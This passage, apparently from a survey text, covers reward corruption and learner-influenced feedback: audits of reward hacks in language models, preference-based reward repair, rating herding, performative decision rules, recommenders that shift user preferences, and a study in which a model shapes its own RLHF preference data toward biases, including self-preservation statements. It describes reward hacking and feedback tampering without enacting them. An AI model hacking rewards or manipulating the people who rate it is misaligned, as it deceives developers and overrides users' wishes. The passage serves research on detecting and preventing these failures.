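With two or four goal tiles, the results were close to the calculated values. With one goal tile, the two higher thresholds did much worse than an even choice would, so the experiment doesn't fully match the simple version of the method. Results also varied greatly between runs, because a learner that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

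In the boat race, circling the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning. Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantilizing learner could give up about 20% of its observed reward and choose among winning routes, which would work because there are many of them. It would not work at the news site if the learner had many ways to rewrite the click counter, because most of the options it chose from would then be corrupt. The designer therefore needs to know how common corruption is among the options that look best, not just among all options.

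Most environments don't let a learner collect a high reward by staying in one state. For these, Everitt and colleagues define a version that chooses among policies whose rewards come from different states. Its guarantee can be much weaker, and they call it unsuitable for practical use because it has to evaluate every policy.

### Audits of accepted responses

For language models, a developer can add correctness labels to the verifier's results. Moya and colleagues call such a label an audit. It reveals whether a response that the verifier accepted is really correct. Their method, projected audit correction, changes each training step as follows:

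1. It computes the gradient of the probability of the hacks that audits have found.
2. It removes the part of this gradient that lies along the reward gradient.
3. It subtracts λ times the remainder from the usual training step.

The second step keeps the correction from slowing the growth of the verifier's acceptance rate. Since every accepted response is either correct or a hack, any probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct responses. Without this step, the correction can suppress correct responses that resemble hacks along with the hacks themselves, and in a simulated bandit problem it initially made both less likely.

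Let g be the reward gradient, h the gradient of the probability of all hacks, and v what remains of h after the second step. If the audits cover every hack that the model might produce, hacks become less likely and correct responses more likely whenever

λ|v|² > h · g.

The left side is the strength of the correction, and the right side is the rate at which ordinary training would make hacks more likely. Partial audits can also work if the hacks they miss respond to training similarly to those they find.

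Moya and colleagues also bound the share of hacks among accepted responses, q, over a period of training. If the correction is always strong enough relative to q, as measured by a constant k, and the pressure toward hacks never exceeds D, then

q(t) ≤ e^(−λkt) × q(0) + (D/(4λk)) × (1 − e^(−λkt)).

For example, with λk = 1 and D = 0.2, the bound falls from an initial share of 0.5 toward 0.05. The theorem assumes exact gradients and continuous training, and it doesn't bound regret.

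The 97.2% correctness in the digit-replacement task came from this correction, with audits of every accepted response. When each accepted response had a one-in-four chance of an audit, correctness was still 95.2%. The developer can estimate the full gradient from a sample by dividing each audited hack's contribution by its audit probability, as Exp3 divides each loss by the probability of playing the arm. The estimate is correct on average, but noisy if audits are rare.

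The rules of this task determine the right answer, so accurate audits are easy. On a task where each review took an expert an hour, auditing a quarter of all accepted responses would be expensive. The theorem also assumes that every audit is accurate. If the auditor mistakes some hacks for correct responses, the earlier impossibility results apply to the responses that both the verifier and the auditor accept. An audit therefore helps only if its errors differ from the verifier's.

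### Repairing a reward function from preferences

A designer may find it easier to compare two examples of behavior than to assign each one a reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses such comparisons to correct a flawed reward function instead of learning a new one from scratch. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), adds a learned correction to the designer's reward for each state transition.

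PBRR trains a policy on the current reward function and shows a person examples of its behavior alongside examples from a reference policy, such as an older system. If the person's preference matches the original reward function's ranking, PBRR tries to leave those rewards alone. If it doesn't, PBRR mainly lowers the rewards in the example the person rejected, because reward hacking usually exploits rewards that are too high. It then trains a new policy and repeats the process.

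Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a regret bound for a version that also explores deliberately. They assume that an episode's true total reward is a linear function of d known features, and that the probability that a person prefers the better of two episodes is a logistic function of the difference in their true rewards. If the transitions are known, regret over T rounds of comparison is of order κd√T, up to logarithmic factors and treating the sizes of the features and their weights as fixed. The √T rate remains if the learner also has to learn the transitions.

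Here too, κ is large when the logistic curve is nearly flat, because the person then almost always prefers the better episode and each answer gives little information about how much better it is. If total rewards range up to 10, κ is about 22,000. With ten features, and ignoring other constants, the bound would fall below the largest possible regret only after about 500 million comparisons.

The experiments used a version without deliberate exploration, so the regret bound doesn't cover them. A weaker theorem covers this version and guarantees that the learned policy, once it stops changing, is at least as good as the reference policy. This guarantee holds if the preferences contain no errors and rank examples by how much value their actions lose compared with the best ones. The comparisons must also include everything that either policy might do.

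Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on pandemic restrictions, insulin doses, traffic control and a small gardening task, with three runs of each. By the end, PBRR matched or outperformed every alternative that didn't have access to the true reward. In the insulin task, however, training a policy on the repaired reward for longer than usual eventually lowered the policy's performance on the true reward, so the repaired reward probably still had some exploitable errors.

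All the preferences in these experiments came from a simulation that used the true reward. In the gardening task, an agent should water tomatoes, but visiting a sprinkler makes them all appear watered. The simulated preferences were based on which tomatoes were actually dry, but a person who saw only how the tomatoes looked might prefer the agent at the sprinkler. PBRR would then treat the flawed reward function as correct.

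## What if the feedback comes from people whom the learner influences?

A learner can have sublinear regret when people's feedback depends on what it showed them before, but only if that feedback keeps providing information about the options themselves. The learner may influence people's reports, behavior or preferences. If it changes their preferences, someone also has to choose which preferences define regret, and the same policy can have low regret under one choice and high regret under another.

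### Ratings that follow earlier ratings

People often rate an item more favorably if others have already praised it. In *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback*, Tang and Ho (2019) cite a study by Muchnik and co-authors in which a forum post was more likely to receive upvotes if the platform added one as soon as the post appeared. Tang and Ho ask whether a platform that sees only such ratings can still learn which content is best.

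In their model, each arm is an item, such as an article, with an unknown quality q, the probability that a user has a good experience with it. That experience is the true reward, 1 or 0, but the learner sees only whether the user's rating is positive. Regret compares the learner's true rewards with those of the best article. Let n be the number of earlier ratings of an article and p the share of them that are positive. Tang and Ho study two ways in which users might respond to this history:

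- Under average herding, the probability of a positive rating depends on q and p. It might be wq + (1 − w)p, for example, where w is the weight that users give to their own experience.
- Under beta herding, the probability is (mq + np)/(m + n). Users treat each earlier rating as one piece of evidence and their own experience as worth m pieces.

Under average herding, a user's own experience has the same weight w no matter how many ratings there are. Under beta herding with m = 10, the weight of that experience is 1/2 after 10 ratings, 1/10 after 90 and 1/100 after 990.

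Average herding allows low regret because the effect of early luck fades. If p is above q, the next rating is positive with probability less than p, so the average tends to fall, and with the formula above it converges to q. Under other forms of average herding, the average can converge to a value other than q, but a learner that knows how users respond can correct for this. For instance, if the probability of a positive rating is 0.5q + 0.4p + 0.1, a long-run average of 0.67 indicates a quality of 0.6.

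Tang and Ho's algorithm, Avg-UCB, makes this correction and widens UCB's bonus when the average converges slowly. If w is at least 1/2, its regret is of order √(T ln T) whatever the gaps, about the same as for unbiased ratings. If w is smaller, each inferior arm with a gap of Δ adds regret of order

(ln T)^(1/(2w)) / Δ^(1/w − 1).

For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, this is about 138 when w is 1/2 and about 191,000 when w is 1/4. Regret is sublinear in both cases, but strong herding can make learning extremely slow.

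Tang and Ho prove that no algorithm has sublinear regret under beta herding. The information a rating gives about quality is roughly proportional to the square of the weight the user puts on their own experience. This weight falls as 1/n, so the n-th rating contributes only about 1/n², and even infinitely many ratings contain a finite amount of information. Under average herding, each rating contributes about the same amount, so the total grows without limit.

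Under beta herding, the average rating still converges, but its limit depends partly on early luck. The limit is a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters mq and m(1 − q). With m = 10 and a quality of 0.6, its standard deviation is about 0.15. If a second article has a quality of 0.5, it ends up with the higher average about 32% of the time, even after infinitely many ratings of both. The order of the ratings contains no further information, so a learner that began with no idea which article was better can do no better than to choose the one with the higher average. It therefore continues to lose about 0.032 per round on average, however long it runs.

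Hiding earlier ratings from some users can restore the guarantee. Tang and Ho assume that users who see no earlier ratings report their own experience accurately. Their algorithm runs UCB on the first T^α of T users without showing them any ratings, then gives everyone else the article it chose most often. Its regret bound is of order T^(1 − α/2), up to logarithmic factors. For example, hiding the ratings from 1,000 of a million users gives a bound of order 31,600. Tang and Ho present this as a toy example, and the assumption of accurate reports could fail if users already know an article's reputation from elsewhere.

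The same problem can arise outside recommendation. Tang and Ho describe a police department that sends officers to areas with high reported crime. If officers stop more people in areas with a bad record, their reports partly repeat the earlier ones. Under beta herding, the department could never learn the true crime rates from these reports.

### Decision rules that change the people they apply to

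A learner can also change people's behavior, which changes the true reward. For example, forecasts of travel times affect which roads drivers take, and this changes the travel times. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) study a learner that repeatedly deploys a decision rule and is judged on how the rule performs after people respond to it.

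Let a be the rule, described by a list of numbers, and let D(a) be the distribution of people's data z when the learner uses that rule. The reward for applying a to a person with data z is r(z, a), and V(a) is its average over D(a). Then

performative regret = T × max over a of V(a) − E[V(a(1)) + … + V(a(T))].

The benchmark includes people's reaction to the best rule, so this is policy regret for a population that responds immediately.

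Suppose the news site chooses a share a of sensational headlines each week. The average trust of its readers is z = 1 − 0.8a, and a reader with trust z gives a reward of z(0.5 + 0.5a). The best share is 1/8, which earns 0.506. But sensational headlines earn more at any fixed level of trust, so a site that keeps making the best choice for last week's readers moves to a = 1, where it earns 0.2, and stays there. This choice is called performatively stable because it is the best one for the readers it creates. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that many existing methods converge only to stable choices, so their performative regret can be linear.

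The learner could treat each rule as an arm and observe only a noisy value of V(a). But if it also has data about individual readers and knows the reward function, it can calculate what any other rule would have earned from those same readers. For example, after a week with a = 0.5, average trust is 0.6, and a share of 0.4 would have earned 0.42 from these readers. The learner then only has to find out how the other rule would have changed the readers themselves.

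Two numbers limit this uncertainty. The sensitivity ε is the most that people's data can shift per unit of change in the rule, and L is the most that the reward can change per unit of change in the data. Another rule's true value therefore differs from its calculated reward by at most Lε times the distance between the two rules. In the example, L is 1 and ε is 0.8, so the true value of a share of 0.4 must be between 0.34 and 0.50, and it is 0.476.

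The algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues uses these limits to eliminate rules. It deploys a set of rules that are spread out over the remaining possibilities, and it discards any rule whose highest possible value is below the guaranteed value of another. It can thus reject a whole region of rules without trying any of them. It then repeats the process with more data and smaller distances between the rules. Up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the complexity of the reward function, its regret is of order

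√T + (Lε)^(d/(d+2)) × T^((d+1)/(d+2)).

Here d is the zooming dimension, which is at most the number of parameters in a rule and is smaller if nearly optimal rules lie in a small region.

Treating rules as ordinary arms gives a bound with only the second term, but with Lε replaced by a larger number that also includes how quickly the reward changes with the rule for a fixed population. Suppose d is 2, Lε is 0.01 and this rate is at most 1. After a million rounds, ignoring constants, the ordinary approach has regret of order 31,800, compared with 4,200 for the new algorithm. If people don't react at all, the new algorithm's figure falls to 1,000, while the ordinary approach's hardly changes.

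To get this improvement, the learner needs samples of people's data under each rule it deploys, the formula for the reward, and upper limits on L and ε. A site that records only its total clicks can't calculate what reward another rule would have produced. The population must also depend only on the current rule. If readers take months to regain their trust, this week's data partly reflect earlier rules, and the theorem doesn't apply.

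Knowing the form of the reaction helps further. In a location family, each unit of change in the rule shifts people's data by a fixed but unknown amount. This happens, for example, when applicants change their features to raise their score under a linear formula and the effort required is quadratic in the change. The learner can then estimate the shift as it would in a linear bandit, and regret is of order √T for a fixed number of parameters, even if V(a) is very irregular.

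### Tastes that change with exposure

Recommendations can also change what people enjoy. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, model boredom in more detail than the recovering arms discussed earlier, which depend only on the time since the last play. Each arm has a hidden satiation level s, which changes as follows:

next s = γ × (s + 1 if the learner plays the arm, or s + 0 if not) + noise.

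An arm's reward is b − λs, where b is its reward when fresh, s is the person's boredom with it, and λ sets how much boredom lowers the reward. Each play adds to s, and the effect of that play is then multiplied by γ < 1 every round.

With two songs, b = 1, λ = γ = 0.5 and no noise, repeating one song gives rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, falling toward 0.5. Alternating between the songs averages about 0.83 per round in the long run. A greedy learner alternates, and Liu and colleagues prove that greedy play is optimal whenever all arms have the same b, λ and γ and there is no noise. When the arms differ, it can be better to let a favorite recover for longer than a greedy learner would.

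Planning the whole game is difficult, but planning w rounds at a time loses little. If γ and λ now denote the largest values among the arms, each stretch of w rounds loses at most λγ/(1 − γ)², which is 1 in the example. Plans of 1,000 rounds therefore lose at most 1,000 over a million rounds. A learner that doesn't know the dynamics can first play each arm repeatedly to estimate them, then plan. Liu and colleagues report that this approach has sublinear regret compared with planning w rounds ahead.

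Boredom lowers the reward of what a person has just seen, but exposure can also create a taste for it. In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, a 2023 paper, a recommender shows a menu of k of n items, the person picks one, and the person's preferences depend on a record of earlier choices. One of the paper's algorithms starts by offering the items that the person has chosen least, until the record is nearly balanced. It then estimates the person's preferences and chooses menus that steer the record toward a target mixture of items. It estimates the preferences again whenever the record has moved too far from where it was at the last estimate. The algorithm therefore changes the person's tastes in order to learn about them, and keeps managing them as it pursues the target.

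### Which preferences should define regret?

A person whose preferences change may judge the same recommendation differently before and after the change. To represent this, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) introduced dynamic-reward MDPs in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The model extends an ordinary MDP with a cognitive state, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the learner's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another. A reward function can also evaluate actions that the learner takes while the person is in a different cognitive state.

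Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he saw them. The table gives his rewards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Bob's preferences | Ordinary content | Conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0 |
| Changed | 0 | 1 |

Conspiracy content gives Bob the changed preferences in the next round, and ordinary content restores the original ones. We can compare two policies over ten rounds, both starting with Bob's original preferences.

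| Policy | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences in each round | Judged by final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ordinary content | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Always conspiracy content | 0 | 9 | 10 |

Always showing conspiracy content is the worst policy by Bob's initial preferences but the best by his preferences in each round, because he dislikes only the first item. Over T rounds, always showing ordinary content has a regret of 0.45T − 1 by the preferences in each round, and always showing conspiracy content has a regret of 0.55T by the initial ones. No learner can keep both kinds of regret sublinear, because, apart from a constant, every round adds at least 0.45 to one of them.

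Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | How it judges the learner's actions | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences in each round | Can favor making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By the preferences at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Initial reward | By the preferences at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
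| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | Rules out improving on that path, and can still lead to harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the preferences in each round, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, one round ahead | Can favor clickbait and makes the system less capable |
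| Privileged reward | By one reward function that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Must be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could have, with no such policy clearly better | Often allows only inaction |

A system that maximizes reward as judged by a person's initial preferences may still change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who wants to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. Such a system pushes him to become a poet and keeps him writing after he has come to hate it.

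Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks are closest to maximizing real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. With this objective, planning further ahead can make the problem worse. A learner that looks only one round ahead never shows Bob conspiracy content, because he would dislike it immediately. UCRL2 plans further ahead, and in a long enough game it must show him such content in nearly every round to keep its regret low. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for problems with two reward functions and a permanent, predictable change from one to the other. If the person can get a higher average reward after the change, a system that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough period will cause the change.

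However, a short planning horizon is not a reliable safeguard. Clickbait does delayed harm, like the news site's sensational headlines, so a short-sighted system chooses it even when a far-sighted one may not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Once the designer has chosen an objective that assigns a total reward to every possible course of events, they can rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP, if necessary with the whole history as the state. But a regret bound for this MDP can't justify the objective. The learner also needs suitable feedback. After Bob's preferences have changed, his clicks are not direct evidence of how he would originally have judged the content, so a designer who wants to use his initial preferences has to measure them before the system changes them.

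### A model that shapes its own preference data

Language models can influence their feedback without changing anyone's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between responses the model has written. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to get a higher predicted reward. Each choice shows which response someone preferred, but not why. If the preferred responses also share an unwanted feature, the reward model may learn to reward that feature.

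In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model to have this problem. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, so that about half its responses to prompts containing "can you" were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poorer and didn't. They collected four responses to each of 5,120 prompts and had another language model, GPT-4.1, rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each prompt, the highest- and lowest-ranked responses formed a preference pair.

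In 41.2% of these pairs, only the preferred response mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the rejected one did. With human raters, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%. A preference for the word doesn't explain GPT-4.1's results, because when two responses were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model that Hahm and colleagues trained on the pairs preferred the one with "AI" 76.9% of the time.

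The next table shows how often responses mentioned AI before and after optimization. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the model to increase the predicted reward, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it directly on the pairs. "Best of 16" means the model writes 16 responses and the reward model selects one.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PPO or DPO | 19.4% | 100% |
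| Best of 16 | 20% | 60% |
| Best of 16, responses with the word only slightly better | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Best of 16, no trigger phrase needed | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| PPO on an ordinary Qwen3-4B, using the biased pairs | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| PPO on an ordinary Llama-3.2-3B, using the biased pairs | 11.0% | 15.0% |

When responses with and without the word were about equally good, selection did not increase its use, so the link between the word and quality caused the effect. Hahm and colleagues found the same pattern for nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and statements favoring the model's own preservation. In another test, the effect appeared even when only 5% of the preference pairs favored the word and the rest came from an ordinary dataset.

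The two ordinary models changed much less than the specially built one, which suggests that biased data alone have a weaker effect than a model that keeps producing the biased choices. Best-of-n selection with four independent reward models also increased the word's use, even though those reward models preferred responses without it. They scored quality, and the model rarely wrote a good response without the word, so even an accurate reward model often couldn't select one.

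Existing remedies mostly gave up quality to reduce the bias. Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to resist reward hacking. With one, the share of responses mentioning AI reached 100%, and the trained model's responses beat the original model's more than 90% of the time. The other two kept the share to at most 59% and 67%, but the trained models' responses won only 64% and 70% of the time. Repeatedly collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model reduced the bias by the fifth round, but quality also improved more slowly. A method for detecting the two kinds of response had a false positive rate of 56%.

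Raters could expose the problem by comparing responses that differ only in the suspect word. GPT-4.1 preferred the version without the word when it made this comparison. This method prevents the model being trained from influencing which responses are compared, but the developer has to know which feature to test. The experiment also shows only that the problem can occur, not how often it does. Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and bias themselves, and they say that whether such links arise in normal training is still an open question.

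### Ordinary dynamics or corruption?

A designer can treat the learner's influence as ordinary dynamics by including people's reactions in the state. Alternatively, the designer can treat it as corruption, where the changed feedback is a wrong report of some true reward, as in a corrupt reward MDP.

Satiation is a good reason to treat some preference changes as ordinary dynamics. A listener who is tired of a song enjoys it less, and restoring the rating to its original level would produce worse playlists. Some systems are also useful because they change people. Carroll and colleagues mention teaching and therapy, where a rule against all influence would defeat the purpose. A designer who dismisses every later preference as corrupt also disregards people who changed their minds for good reasons.

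The case for treating influenced feedback as corrupted is clearest when the true reward stays fixed. Under beta herding, an article's quality doesn't change when early users happen to like it, so later ratings that copy theirs are less informative. In the tampering experiment, raters wanted good responses throughout, but the reward model inferred the wrong preferences from their choices. Treating these effects as ordinary dynamics would count high ratings as success even if the learner had produced them by influencing the raters.

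Bob's case is harder because his changed preferences are real, but the system caused them against his original wishes. If his later approval counts as ordinary reward, the change is justified by the approval it produced. Adding up his rewards from before and after the change also assumes that both are on the same scale, which Carroll and colleagues doubt. But calling his later preferences corrupt requires a reason to trust the original ones more, and the model doesn't provide one.

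Carroll and colleagues show this with a second example that has the same rewards and transitions. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to tell her to exercise. If it tells her anyway, she becomes energetic and is glad of it, and then wants it to keep pushing her even when she is tired. Many people who would object to what happened to Bob might approve of the trainer. Any objective that uses only the rewards and transitions has to treat the two cases alike, so the designer needs other information to distinguish them, such as whether the system persuaded the person honestly.
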